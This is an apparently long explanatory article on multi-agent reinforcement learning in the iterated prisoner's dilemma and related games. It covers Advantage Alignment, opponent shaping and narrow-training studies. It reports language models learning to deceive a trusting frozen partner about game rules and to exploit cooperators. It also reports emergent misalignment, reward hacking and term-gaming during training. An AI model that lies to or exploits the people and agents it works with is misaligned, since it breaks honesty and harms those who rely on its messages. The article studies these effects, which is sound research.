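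The results contradicted the warnings against cleverness and envy. Many of the best strategies were complicated, and the winners were often mildly exploitative. But strategies that try to extort every opponent did poorly, probably because they cannot settle into cooperation with strong players.

The evidence on generosity is mixed. Across all entrants, strategies that cooperated more often after an opponent's defection ranked worse in every kind of tournament, yet the winners typically cooperated after about half of their opponents' defections. Both findings can be true if forgiving occasionally works better than never forgiving, and always forgiving works worse than either.

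Glynatsi and colleagues add a new recommendation, to adapt to the field. In most kinds of tournament, the winner cooperated about as often as the average entrant. This advice is hard to follow directly because a player sees only its own match, not the average. Tit-for-tat comes close by copying each opponent, which may help explain its early success.

Most of these findings do not hold in very short matches. In the early version of the study, Glynatsi and Knight also reported results for all tournaments with random endings, including those in which the average match lasted only a round or two. Always-defect ranked second in these results, with a median rank of 0.014. Even in a field of up to 195 strategies, cooperation gives a player no advantage when there are too few rounds to punish a defector.

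### Opponents from outside the library

No one has cleanly tested the trained strategies against held-out opponents. Harper and colleagues tested them mainly on the library that had supplied their training opponents. Most of the training used an older version of the library, without DBS and several other programs, so the tournament did include some unfamiliar opponents, but the paper doesn't report scores against them separately. The random tournaments changed which opponents appeared together and how often, but drew them from the same collection. High scores in both studies therefore show that the search worked and that the strategies it found still do well in a reshuffled pool, but they are weak evidence of how those strategies would do against unfamiliar opponents.

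The closest thing to an outside test of the trained strategies is a tournament against Axelrod's original entries, only a few of which are on Harper and colleagues' player list. Knight and colleagues added 209 library strategies, including the trained ones, to the 63 originals one at a time. An original entry won every tournament, and in 85% of them it was tit-for-tat. When they added four at once, a newcomer won fewer than 2% of 77 million tournaments. Strategies that dominated the library rarely, if ever, took first place in a field made up almost entirely of other people's programs. These figures count only winners, so a trained strategy may have come a close second.

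When all 272 strategies played together, the trained ones led again, taking eleven of the top sixteen places. Tit-for-tat came 57th. But more than three quarters of the strategies came from the library. Adding the originals, though they were a minority, lifted Omega tit-for-tat, a human design that can break out of cycles of retaliation, from 12th place to third.

Training against many opponents thus changed which strategies the search found. The best response to this library was to reciprocate and to exploit only opponents that had exposed a weakness. But it was still a best response to a particular set of opponents, and a strategy's rank could change by dozens of places when that set changed.

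## Self-play that ends in mutual defection

The search over the Axelrod library learned from well over a hundred programs, many of which punished defection. In self-play, the opponent punishes defection only if the learner itself has learned to do so. *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) found that simple learners had trouble cooperating with each other, and that pairs with no memory of earlier rounds never cooperated. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that pairs trained by reinforcement learning averaged −1.98 points a round, where permanent mutual defection gives −2 and full cooperation gives −1.

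Unlike those learners, which began with no knowledge of the game, a language model starts with habits from a vast amount of human writing, including a good deal about fairness, and usually cooperates at first. Piche and colleagues (November 2025, since revised) tested whether this keeps self-play from ending in mutual defection.

### Three games with something to share

All three of their games have two players, called Alice and Bob in the prompts, and last ten rounds. One is the prisoner's dilemma with moves labelled A and B.

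In Split No-Comm, Alice and Bob divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each round without talking. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players see all the values. One kind is always worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob, another is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and the third is worth the same to both. The players state at the same time how many of each item they want to keep. If they claim more than ten of an item in total, the program divides that item in proportion to their claims.

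Suppose hats are worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob, books are worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and balls are worth 10 to both. If each player takes the items it values more and they split the balls evenly, each scores 150. If both claim everything, each gets half of everything and scores 105. If only Alice claims everything, she scores about 172 and Bob about 83.

Trust-and-Split, the coin game from the GPT-OSS-120B experiment, adds conversation and private information. Two players divide ten coins, and neither can see the other's hand. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other, so the players have to talk to find out who should get the coins. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they claim. The program reveals the hands and claims before the next round, so a player can respond to a lie or a greedy claim.

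Greedy play means defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and claiming everything in the other two games. The rules imply these average scores per round, if the hands in Trust-and-Split are honestly reported and the equally valued item in Split No-Comm is worth 1 or 10 equally often:

| | Both share | Both greedy | Greedy player facing a sharer | Sharer facing a greedy player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
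| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | 141.7 | 68.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 25 |

The temptation to be greedy is much weaker in the two dividing games than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, greed towards a sharer gains 2 points and mutual greed loses 2. In Trust-and-Split, the gain is 2.5 points and the loss is 22.5.

### The drift to greedy play

Piche and colleagues trained open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, here about 0.1% of the model's size. Their baseline, which they call multi-agent GRPO, is self-play in which each side gets credit only for its own points.

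Every model family ended in greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above the greedy score and drifted down to it. In the dividing games, the Qwen models briefly rose above the greedy score and then fell to it, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to it. In Split No-Comm, the trained players claimed the maximum of every item, including the ones they valued less.

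The players in Trust-and-Split told each other honestly which hand they held, and then both claimed all the coins. If the partner will claim everything regardless of the message, lying earns no extra reward, so training does not push the model away from the honesty it started with. Honest messages from these players are therefore poor evidence that they would be honest with a partner who acted on what they said.

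The rewards in these games could easily have supported cooperation. The training discounted each later round of the prisoner's dilemma by a factor of 0.9, and against tit-for-tat, cooperating scores higher than defecting at any factor above 2/3. In Split No-Comm, one greedy round against a tit-for-tat player would gain about 14 points and then lose about 59 in the next round. But neither learner was reciprocating yet, so each did better on every move by taking the 14 points, even though the gain was small.

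The fixed length of ten rounds is also an unlikely cause. The prompt for Split No-Comm mentions multiple rounds but doesn't give the number. A player could still learn the length from experience, but Piche and colleagues trained other players on the same ten-round games with a different update, and those players kept cooperating.

Rewarding each player for the sum of both players' points can prevent mutual defection, but it also removes the dilemma during training, so players have no reason to learn retaliation. Piche and colleagues trained players this way in Trust-and-Split. The players achieved the highest possible score with each other, but they also cooperated with greedy players, who took the maximum from them.

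Small learners do not always end up in mutual defection, and the payoffs strongly affect whether they do. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, Waltman and Kaymak (2006) studied pairs that remember nothing about earlier rounds and so cannot reciprocate. They proved that, with one common exploration method and almost no exploration, such pairs settle on cooperation if mutual cooperation beats mutual defection by more than twice what a lone cooperator loses compared with mutual defection. The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 lie exactly on the boundary, since 3 − 1 equals 2 × (1 − 0). In simulations with payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0, at least 48 of 50 pairs ended up cooperating at every learning rate they tried, while with 10, 6, 3 and 0 none did. Cooperation was much rarer with another common exploration method.

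Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues (2017), in *The resilience of cooperation in a dilemma game*, found that their learners defected most of the time, but an accidental round of mutual cooperation sometimes started a long cooperative spell, and 11% of all games ended with both players cooperating. These learners also had no memory of earlier rounds, and the payoff for mutual cooperation was 4.1 instead of 3. In their setting, such spells can start only if that payoff is above 4. Together with the optimistic learners of Bertrand and colleagues, these results are a reason not to assume that self-play always ends in mutual defection. Piche and colleagues nevertheless found that several language models, trained with a standard method on three different sets of payoffs, did end in mutual defection.

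### Learning that takes the partner's learning into account

An ordinary update raises a player's score against the partner's current policy. Foerster and colleagues proposed LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which instead raises the score the player would get after the partner's next update. LOLA predicts how one ordinary update would change the partner's policy, works out how that change depends on the player's own policy, and adjusts the player's policy to steer the partner's learning to the player's benefit. For example, retaliation may lose the player points now, but it makes the partner's next update favour cooperation.

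Foerster and colleagues tested this on policies that consist of five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible previous rounds. Across 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 points a round, close to the score for full cooperation. Their play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners.

A player can steer a partner's learning to its own advantage. When one LOLA learner played one ordinary learner, the LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) studied LOLA learners that look many updates ahead. When a new ordinary learner was trained against a frozen policy from such a run, it learned to cooperate on terms that favoured the frozen policy.

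The same ambiguity appears with language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes ShapeLLM, in which a language model repeatedly plays an opponent that updates its weights between games. The prompt includes a running summary of past moves so that the model can learn to influence how the opponent changes. According to Piche and colleagues, models trained this way can steer opponents into positions where they are easy to exploit. A method that accounts for the partner's learning should therefore be tested for its effect on partners as well as for the model's own scores.

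The computation LOLA needs also grows with the square of the number of parameters. This is manageable for five probabilities but not for a language model, so Piche and colleagues used a related method that needs less computation.

### How Advantage Alignment works

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the partner learns to maximise its own score and chooses a move more often the more that move is worth to it. A player can then influence the partner by changing what the partner's moves are worth. If the player answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, cooperating becomes more valuable to the partner, and the partner will learn to do it more.

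Duque and colleagues showed that this influence reduces to one extra term in an ordinary reinforcement learning update. Let Aₜ be the player's advantage in round t. In the language-model version, this is the player's discounted points from that round to the end of the game, minus the average for the other games in its group. Let Bₜ be the partner's advantage in the same round. Multi-agent GRPO makes the text written in round t more or less probable according to Aₜ alone. Advantage Alignment uses

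credit in round t = Aₜ + βγ · Bₜ · (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

The sum in brackets measures how well the player has done so far, with recent rounds counting most. β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is a discount factor.

Consider a player whose only earlier round gave it an advantage of +2 because the partner cooperated. Say that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the player and +2 for the partner, while defecting has +1 for the player and −2 for the partner. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values in the prisoner's dilemma experiment, the extra term for cooperating is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × (0.9 × 2) = 1.62. The total credit is −1 + 1.62 = 0.62, so the update makes cooperation more likely, even though cooperating costs the player a point. These invented numbers give the following credits:

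| | After good treatment (+2) | After bad treatment (−2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate now | +0.62 | −2.62 |
| Defect now | −0.62 | +2.62 |

Under plain GRPO, both columns would show −1 for cooperating and +1 for defecting. The extra term is positive when the player has been doing well and its move helps the partner, or when it has been doing badly and its move hurts the partner. The term therefore reinforces returning favours and injuries, and discourages the opposite. This encourages reciprocity without anyone having to program in tit-for-tat.

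It also pushes towards a larger r, the partner's response to the player's last move, in the inequality 1 + x > 3dr. Independent learning lacks this push at the start. Once r is large enough, the ordinary part of the update also favours cooperation. Duque and colleagues trained small recurrent networks this way on a 16-round prisoner's dilemma. Averaged over ten runs, the networks' play closely resembled tit-for-tat.

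The coefficient β sets the strength of the extra term. At zero, the method is just multi-agent GRPO and collapses. If β is too high, the extra term outweighs the player's own score. Piche and colleagues found that players could then increase the term by producing bad results for themselves, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. They used the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greedy play, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

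The update also requires Bₜ, the other player's advantage, so whoever runs the training must know how many points that player earned. In self-play these points are already known, since one program scores both sides. The requirement would be an obstacle in training against people or another company's model, whose goals are usually not recorded. After training, the player needs only the text of the game.

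### Against itself, cooperators and defectors

Piche and colleagues trained eight Advantage Alignment players for each game, differing only in random seed, and tested them against themselves and against players that always share or are always greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma and Split No-Comm, these opponents were simple scripts. Trust-and-Split requires conversation, so there they used the greedy players trained with multi-agent GRPO and the cooperators trained on the sum of both players' points.

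In the prisoner's dilemma, the players earned close to 3 points a round against themselves and against always-cooperate. Against always-defect they earned slightly less than 1, as tit-for-tat does, and they also played tit-for-tat in the recorded games.

In Split No-Comm, players averaged 111.38 when paired with themselves, about 87% of the 127.5 that perfect sharing would give. An early version of the paper describes their strategy in this game as closer to grim trigger, with a single defection sometimes leading to lasting greed. The revised version includes a game in which the player retaliated for two rounds and then returned to sharing. The difference matters when playing strangers, because a player that never forgives can lose a whole match over one misunderstanding.

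In Trust-and-Split, the players cooperated with themselves and with the cooperators, and were almost always greedy towards greedy partners. They learned to claim nearly all the coins with the winning hand and nearly none with the losing one. In one recorded game, Alice retaliates and then forgives. Bob claims all ten coins with the losing hand, and Alice does the same when she has the losing hand in the next round. Bob then claims nothing, and Alice gives up the coins the next time she holds the losing hand.

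These are good results against held-out opponents, but those opponents were few and extreme. Testing against a partner that defects now and then, or by accident, would show more about how well the players forgive. Advantage Alignment players also fail to exploit always-cooperate, earning 3 points a round when they could earn 5 by defecting. The evolved strategies that never make a test defection fall short in the same way.

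The averages also hide some failures. Two of the eight players in Split No-Comm never rose above the greedy score, and two of the eight in Trust-and-Split ended up always greedy. One run in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. Piche and colleagues trace the bad runs to a growing mismatch between the software that generates the model's text and the software that computes the updates. Over time the two came to assign different probabilities to the same words, which made the updates unreliable, and the models began to break the required format. Training also diverged on Olmo3, another open model.

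If that diagnosis is right, better software might prevent most of the failures. For now, anyone using the method should train several players and test each one, because runs with the same settings can produce either a reciprocator or a defector. A run on one high-end graphics processor takes from 6 hours for the prisoner's dilemma to 48 hours for Trust-and-Split, so training several players is practical at the model size tested.

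### The buffer of past selves

The full method adds the alignment term and the buffer of the agent's past versions to plain GRPO self-play. Piche and colleagues removed each in turn. In the prisoner's dilemma, the full method averaged 2.96 points a round. With the buffer but without the alignment term, it averaged 1.0, the score for mutual defection in every round.

This result suggests that training a player against earlier versions of itself may not provide enough variety. The earlier versions were more cooperative than the later ones, but a player still scores more by defecting against a cooperative opponent that does not retaliate. Piche and colleagues also report that the buffer made no noticeable difference when they rewarded players for the sum of both scores.

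Removing the buffer but keeping the alignment term was just as damaging in Split No-Comm. The average fell from 111.38 to 82.72, almost exactly the 82.5 that two greedy players would get.

A theorem from Duque and colleagues helps explain why the term may need the buffer. They proved that Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Once two players reach one, the extra term contributes nothing to the update. This is reassuring when both players use tit-for-tat, but mutual greed is also an equilibrium, so the extra term doesn't help a pair that has fully settled into it.

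Training against its own past versions can keep a player from settling into defection. An early version that still shares some items gives the current player an occasional good round, while a greedy version gives it bad ones. Against a mixture of the two, the sum in the alignment term is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and the player can learn to treat the two cases differently. Piche and colleagues similarly argue that learners without diverse opponents explore too little and get stuck in defection. They did not test this mechanism separately, for instance by filling the buffer only with greedy versions, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

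### Training against a frozen player

Two greedy players both score low against each other. A greedy learner scores much higher against a trusting partner, such as the frozen GPT-OSS-120B, which accepted the learner's claim that scissors beat rock. Piche and colleagues trained that learner from Qwen-2.5-7B with multi-agent GRPO.

Suppose the learner holds scissors and GPT-OSS-120B holds rock. Each coin is worth 10 points to GPT-OSS-120B and 1 to the learner, so with honest sharing GPT-OSS-120B would get 100 points and the learner nothing. If the learner claims that scissors beat rock and GPT-OSS-120B gives up the coins, the learner gains 10 points and GPT-OSS-120B loses 100. Training still reinforces the lie, because the learner's reward counts only its own points.

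In self-play with the same training method and game, the messages had stayed honest. Deception became profitable against GPT-OSS-120B because it acted on the messages it received. In a recorded game, it spent its reasoning on arithmetic and never considered that the other player might be deceiving it. It was running at low reasoning effort, and with more it might well have caught a false statement about rock, paper, scissors.

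Piche and colleagues ran the same experiment against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, also at low effort. The learner played badly at first, started to exploit its opponent after roughly 150 steps instead of about 50, and kept widening the gap. They did only one run because using GPT-5 nano alone cost about $300. The slower start may be due to a more cautious opponent or to chance. Finding the same weakness in two frozen models is still stronger evidence than finding it in one, though both are weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

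They then froze an Advantage Alignment player and trained a new multi-agent GRPO learner against it. The learner could not gain an advantage over this player and ended up cooperating. The same kind of training destroys cooperation in self-play, but here the partner already reciprocated, so the learner earned more by cooperating.

The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B is not quite even, because the Advantage Alignment player had trained on Trust-and-Split for hundreds of steps and GPT-OSS-120B had not. But the players trained on the sum of both scores had also trained on the game, and greedy players still took the maximum from them. Familiarity with the game therefore cannot explain the result on its own, and the learned retaliation probably explains most of it.

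The test would also miss some small exploits. Full cooperation in Trust-and-Split earns each player about 500 points over ten rounds. A learner that cooperated for nine rounds and grabbed the coins in the tenth would gain 2.5 points on average, or 5 if it also lied successfully about its hand. That is at most 1% of its score, too little to notice in a curve of average rewards.

### More than two players

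Piche and colleagues study only two-player games and leave larger groups to future work. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to any number of players simply by adding up one alignment term for each of the other players, but it does not train language models.

In that version, the player's record of past treatment is a single sum that multiplies every partner's advantage, without tracking who was responsible. If one of three partners defects and the sum turns negative, the term reinforces moves that hurt any of the three, including the two that cooperated. This may be acceptable when everyone draws on a common resource and a player can't single anyone out, but it is a poor fit for games where players choose separately how to treat each partner, such as the three-player prisoner's dilemma worked out earlier.

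## Training against a partner that always cooperates

The frozen Advantage Alignment player made greed unprofitable, so the learner trained against it ended up cooperating. A partner that never retaliates has the opposite effect. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on the iterated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model's reward was its own payoff, and it learned to defect.

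Always defecting is the correct answer to the task if the opponent cooperates whatever the model does, because defecting is the best response to any opponent that doesn't react. The attempts with the most defections always score highest, so training reinforces them, and the model never plays a match in which defecting lowers its score.

The more interesting result concerns tasks outside the game. Jiao and colleagues compared the trained model with the model before training on three tests of social preferences:

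- In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum of money with another, who has no say in the matter.
- Social Value Orientation is an allocation task. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes it as measuring how much weight people give to the welfare of others in relation to their own. A typical choice is between 85 points for each person and 100 for oneself with 50 for the other.
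- The Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements about themselves, for example about deserving admiration or wanting rivals to fail.

Jiao and colleagues found a consistent increase in selfish and individualistic behaviour. They suggest that training on a narrow objective can shift a model's social preferences well beyond the task. If they are right, training against a badly chosen opponent can harm a model's behaviour outside the game, and tests against held-out opponents in the same game would not detect it.

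### Defecting without any training on the game

A model may also defect against an unconditional cooperator because it has worked out that it can do so without being punished. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, without training it on the game. The model played 250 matches of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five scripted opponents: always-cooperate, always-defect, a random player, tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

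The prompt listed up to ten of the most recent rounds and gave the chance of another round as 70%. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat player becomes the better choice when that chance exceeds two thirds.

The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions, one about the kind of opponent and one about the next move. They then read off the probability that the model gave to each answer. Against always-cooperate, the averages at the end of the reasoning were:

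| Rounds | Probability given to the right opponent | Probability of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 11–20 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 21–30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Within a round, the model generally settled on a belief about its opponent before it settled on a decision. Against always-cooperate, the belief typically settled 40% of the way through the reasoning, and the decision only near the end. In one recorded round, the model decided to defect within about five sentences of firmly identifying its opponent. Changes in the belief also predicted later changes in the decision better than the reverse. This held for all five opponents, and the difference was largest for always-cooperate (0.168, compared with 0.032 for grim trigger).

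Identifying the opponent is only part of the cause, because the model also tends to defect when it is unsure. It named the random player correctly only 26% of the time, yet gave defection, the best response, a probability of 0.87. The same tendency hurts it against reciprocal players. Against tit-for-tat, its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten. As mutual defections filled the ten rounds it could see, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for always-defect. Against grim trigger, the probability rose from 0.63 to 0.93, but the first defection had already ended any chance of cooperation.

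The model's choice depends partly on which opponent it infers it is playing, but training only against a partner that always cooperates does not reward that dependence. In one recorded match, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for 23, which earns 136 points. Defecting from the first round earns 150. When the pool contains only one kind of opponent, identifying the opponent earns nothing and here loses 14 points, so reinforcement learning favours defecting at once.

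Jiao and colleagues' model may have learned to defect only after recognising an easy target, or it may have stopped checking and come to treat every opponent as one. In the first case, it could still cooperate with tit-for-tat. Both kinds of player would behave much the same against the training partner, but matches against tit-for-tat before and after training would help to distinguish them.

### A changed preference

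Jiao and colleagues favour the explanation that training changed the model's preferences. The best-known parallel is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026). They trained models on code with hidden security flaws, and the models then also gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

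*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a proposed mechanism in which training a model to behave badly on different narrow tasks appears to push it towards the same internal representation of general misbehaviour. This broad change fits the training data better and is more stable than a change confined to the task. By analogy, a model might become selfish in general more easily than it becomes selfish only in the prisoner's dilemma.

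But Betley and colleagues trained their models on written examples, and the evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models in four games with loopholes and found that the exploits they learned sometimes generalised. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes a model trained only by reinforcement learning that learned to cheat for reward in some contexts but generalised very little beyond that. The spread that Jiao and colleagues observed is therefore plausible in other models or games, but can't be assumed.

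In two of the three tests, the Dictator Game and Social Value Orientation, the other person cannot respond, so the model never loses points by taking more, just as in the training game. A model that carefully maximises its own points would therefore give the same answers as one that takes as much as it can out of habit. The ultimatum game would separate them, because the receiver can reject the split and leave both with nothing, so a careful maximiser has to offer enough to be accepted. This difference matters a lot for robust play, since the careful maximiser would also cooperate with tit-for-tat.

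The questionnaire is harder to explain in this way because it involves no payoffs. There is also evidence that questionnaire answers and conduct are connected in language models. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction from Jiao and colleagues, fine-tuning models on items from personality questionnaires covering narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Training on as few as 36 items shifted the models' behaviour on other measures, in a pattern like that seen in antisocial people.

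However, such scores change easily. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that models' scores on trait questionnaires changed after they played five-round social dilemmas in groups of three, with no change to their weights. Prompt wording can affect behaviour in games just as much. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tested GPT-4o on prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's move. After the other player had defected, GPT-4o still cooperated 95% of the time with the original instructions, but only 2% of the time with a refined prompt.

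A useful control would be to train a second copy of the model on the same game for just as long, but against tit-for-tat. If its narcissism score also rose, the cause would more likely be playing the game than learning to defect.

### A habit of choosing the larger number

The model may instead have learned simply to choose the larger number, since the move worth 5 beats the move worth 3 in every round of training. That habit would also produce the selfish answer in the allocation example above, where the choice is between 100 and 85 for oneself, and in the Dictator Game if the question is how much to keep. On the questionnaire, a higher number means stronger agreement and so a higher narcissism score. Choosing larger numbers could therefore raise all three measures without changing how the model weighs other people's interests.

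In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma2-2b, a small open model from Google, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. When they rewarded the model for its own points, it also made selfish choices on other prompts. But these choices may not reflect a general change in preference. When the researchers swapped the labels of the moves or listed the payoffs in a different order, they found that the model had a habit of favouring a particular word or position.

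Researchers could easily test for such a habit by asking how much the model would give away instead of how much it would keep, or by having it divide losses instead of gains. A selfish model would rather lose 10 points than 50, while a model that favors large numbers would pick 50. They could also reword the questionnaire so that agreement expresses modesty. Of the rival explanations, this one is the easiest to check and would weaken the finding most if it were true.

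### A loss of earlier training

Developers usually train a language model to be considerate after its initial training on text. Further training on a game might weaken this, so the model's selfish play could come more from forgetting how to be fair than from learning to be selfish. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) discusses this kind of forgetting as a partial explanation for emergent misalignment.

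*RL's Razor* gives some evidence that reinforcement learning limits forgetting. At similar performance on a new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept considerably more of their earlier knowledge and abilities than models trained on examples. The paper traces forgetting to how far a model's behaviour on the new task has moved from its original behaviour, and reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original. This protection may be weak here, because a model that starts out cooperative has to change its behaviour a lot to defect in every round, and no solution closer to its original behaviour scores as well.

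*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a more direct test. Training on bad advice in one narrow area made GPT-4o misbehave broadly. It had the same effect on a version that had never received safety training, so losing that training cannot explain the misbehaviour there. Training on good advice in the same areas did not have this effect, so narrow training is not harmful in itself. In models trained on insecure code, training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misbehaviour completely. Such a quick recovery is easier to explain if the earlier behaviour was still there than if training had erased it.

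These results come from training on written answers rather than games, so they don't establish the cause in Jiao and colleagues' case. But they make forgetting less likely to be the main cause. The two remaining explanations, a changed preference and a habit of choosing larger numbers, still need to be told apart.

### Changing the reward instead of the opponents

Tennant and colleagues wanted to give a model moral values through the reward, not to study this spread. They trained it with PPO, the older reinforcement learning method from which GRPO derives, against tit-for-tat or another learner. In further runs, they used other fixed strategies as opponents, including always-cooperate.

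Besides the model's own points, they tried two moral rewards. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. The deontological reward enforces a rule, with a penalty for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round and nothing otherwise. With the payoffs used here and a penalty of 3, each move in any round after the first would earn:

| | Always-cooperate: cooperating | Always-cooperate: defecting | Always-defect: cooperating | Always-defect: defecting |
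|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both players' points | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Penalty alone | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Own points plus penalty | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Either moral reward makes cooperation the correct answer against a partner that always cooperates, so the model no longer learns exploitation even from the narrowest pool. Tennant and colleagues found that the model learned to follow the moral rewards. In some runs they rewarded the model for its own points until episode 500 and then switched to a moral reward, and it unlearned the selfish strategy. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to four other games with different payoffs. Their tests with swapped labels are a reason for some caution here too, because a model that prefers one word can seem to follow a moral principle when that word keeps its meaning from game to game.

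Later work suggests that good behaviour, like bad behaviour, can spread beyond the situations a model was trained on. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover. If training on a game does change a model's general preferences, the choice of reward therefore also affects how the model behaves outside the game.

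The two moral rewards prepare a player badly for defectors. Under the sum of both players' points, cooperating is the better move even against always-defect, which is why the players that Piche and colleagues trained on this reward were exploited. The penalty alone favours neither move once the partner has defected. Combining the penalty with the player's own points works better, because in the table the combination favours cooperating with the cooperator and defecting against the defector, as tit-for-tat does.

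But the model can learn the second half of that behaviour only if some of its training partners defect. If it trains only against always-cooperate, it never plays a round after a partner's defection, so even a well-designed reward for such rounds has no effect on training.

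## A mixed pool of learners and fixed strategies

Adding other opponents to the pool gives a player practice with defectors as well as cooperators. In February 2026, Weis and colleagues at Google reported that small networks trained in such a pool learned to cooperate with each other in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, although each was rewarded only for its own points.

### The pool

Each learner played half of its games against another learner and half against a memory-one strategy, whose chance of cooperating depends only on the previous round. Like the policies in the LOLA experiments, a memory-one strategy consists of five cooperation probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The program drew all five uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Games lasted 100 rounds. Opponents were not labeled, so a learner could tell which kind it faced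 only from the opponent's moves.

Each player scored 1 point for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector scored 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Cooperating instead of defecting therefore always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. Without discounting, if the opponent reacts only to the player's last move, cooperating increases the player's total score when it raises the opponent's chance of cooperating in the next round by more than 50 percentage points.

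Few of the fixed strategies react that strongly. Cooperation is the best response to one in eight of those that respond only to the other player's last move. Averaged over all possible draws, a strategy cooperates half the time after any outcome, so a player that ignored its opponents' moves would do best to defect in every round. The fixed half of the pool therefore rewards a player for finding out which opponents are worth cooperating with, rather than teaching cooperation directly.

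### Two ways to train the learners

Weis and colleagues trained the same kind of network with two methods. The network processes the game one round at a time and carries a memory of 128 numbers from each round to the next.

A2C (advantage actor-critic) is a standard reinforcement learning method. The network outputs a probability of cooperating and an estimate of the points still to come. After each move, the program calculates the move's advantage by adding the points just received to the new estimate and subtracting the old one. Suppose the old estimate was 20 points, the move earned 1, and the new estimate is 22. The advantage is 1 + 22 − 20 = 3, again ignoring discounting. Because this is positive, the update makes that move more probable in that situation. GRPO compares the score with those of other attempts instead of with an estimate.

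The other method, Predictive Policy Improvement or PPI, is closer to how a language model learns:

1. The network learns to predict how the record of a game continues, including both players' moves and the points. It starts with 200,000 games between randomly drawn memory-one strategies.
2. Before each real move, the program uses the network as a simulator. It plays out the next 15 rounds repeatedly for each possible move and averages the points.
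3. The program multiplies the predicted probability of each move by e^(β × average points) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A larger β shifts the player's choice more strongly towards the better-scoring move.
4. After 20,000 games played this way, the program trains the network again from scratch on all the games so far. The network thus learns to predict the improved play. The cycle runs 30 times.

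The simulated opponent behaves as the network predicts, so expected retaliation lowers the estimated value of defecting. Unlike Advantage Alignment, neither method includes the other player's points in the update. Neither method calculates how the other player's weights will change.

### Removing the fixed strategies or adding a label

With the mixed pool, learners trained by either method ended up cooperating with each other. The results are averages over ten random seeds. Weis and colleagues then changed the set-up in two ways to see what the cooperation depended on.

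Without the fixed strategies, learners met only each other, and both methods ended in mutual defection. PPI's initial games also changed, from games between memory-one strategies to games of random moves, so either change could have caused the defection. A2C has no initial games, so its result is easier to interpret.

In the other test, the fixed strategies stayed in the pool, but the learner received a label at the start of every game. The label gave the opponent's cooperation probabilities if it was a fixed strategy, or a row of zeros if it was another learner. Both methods again ended in mutual defection.

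This result is the more informative of the two because the labelled learners faced the same variety of opponents as the successful ones. Variety in the pool was therefore not enough to produce cooperation, and the learners also had to work out who they were facing.

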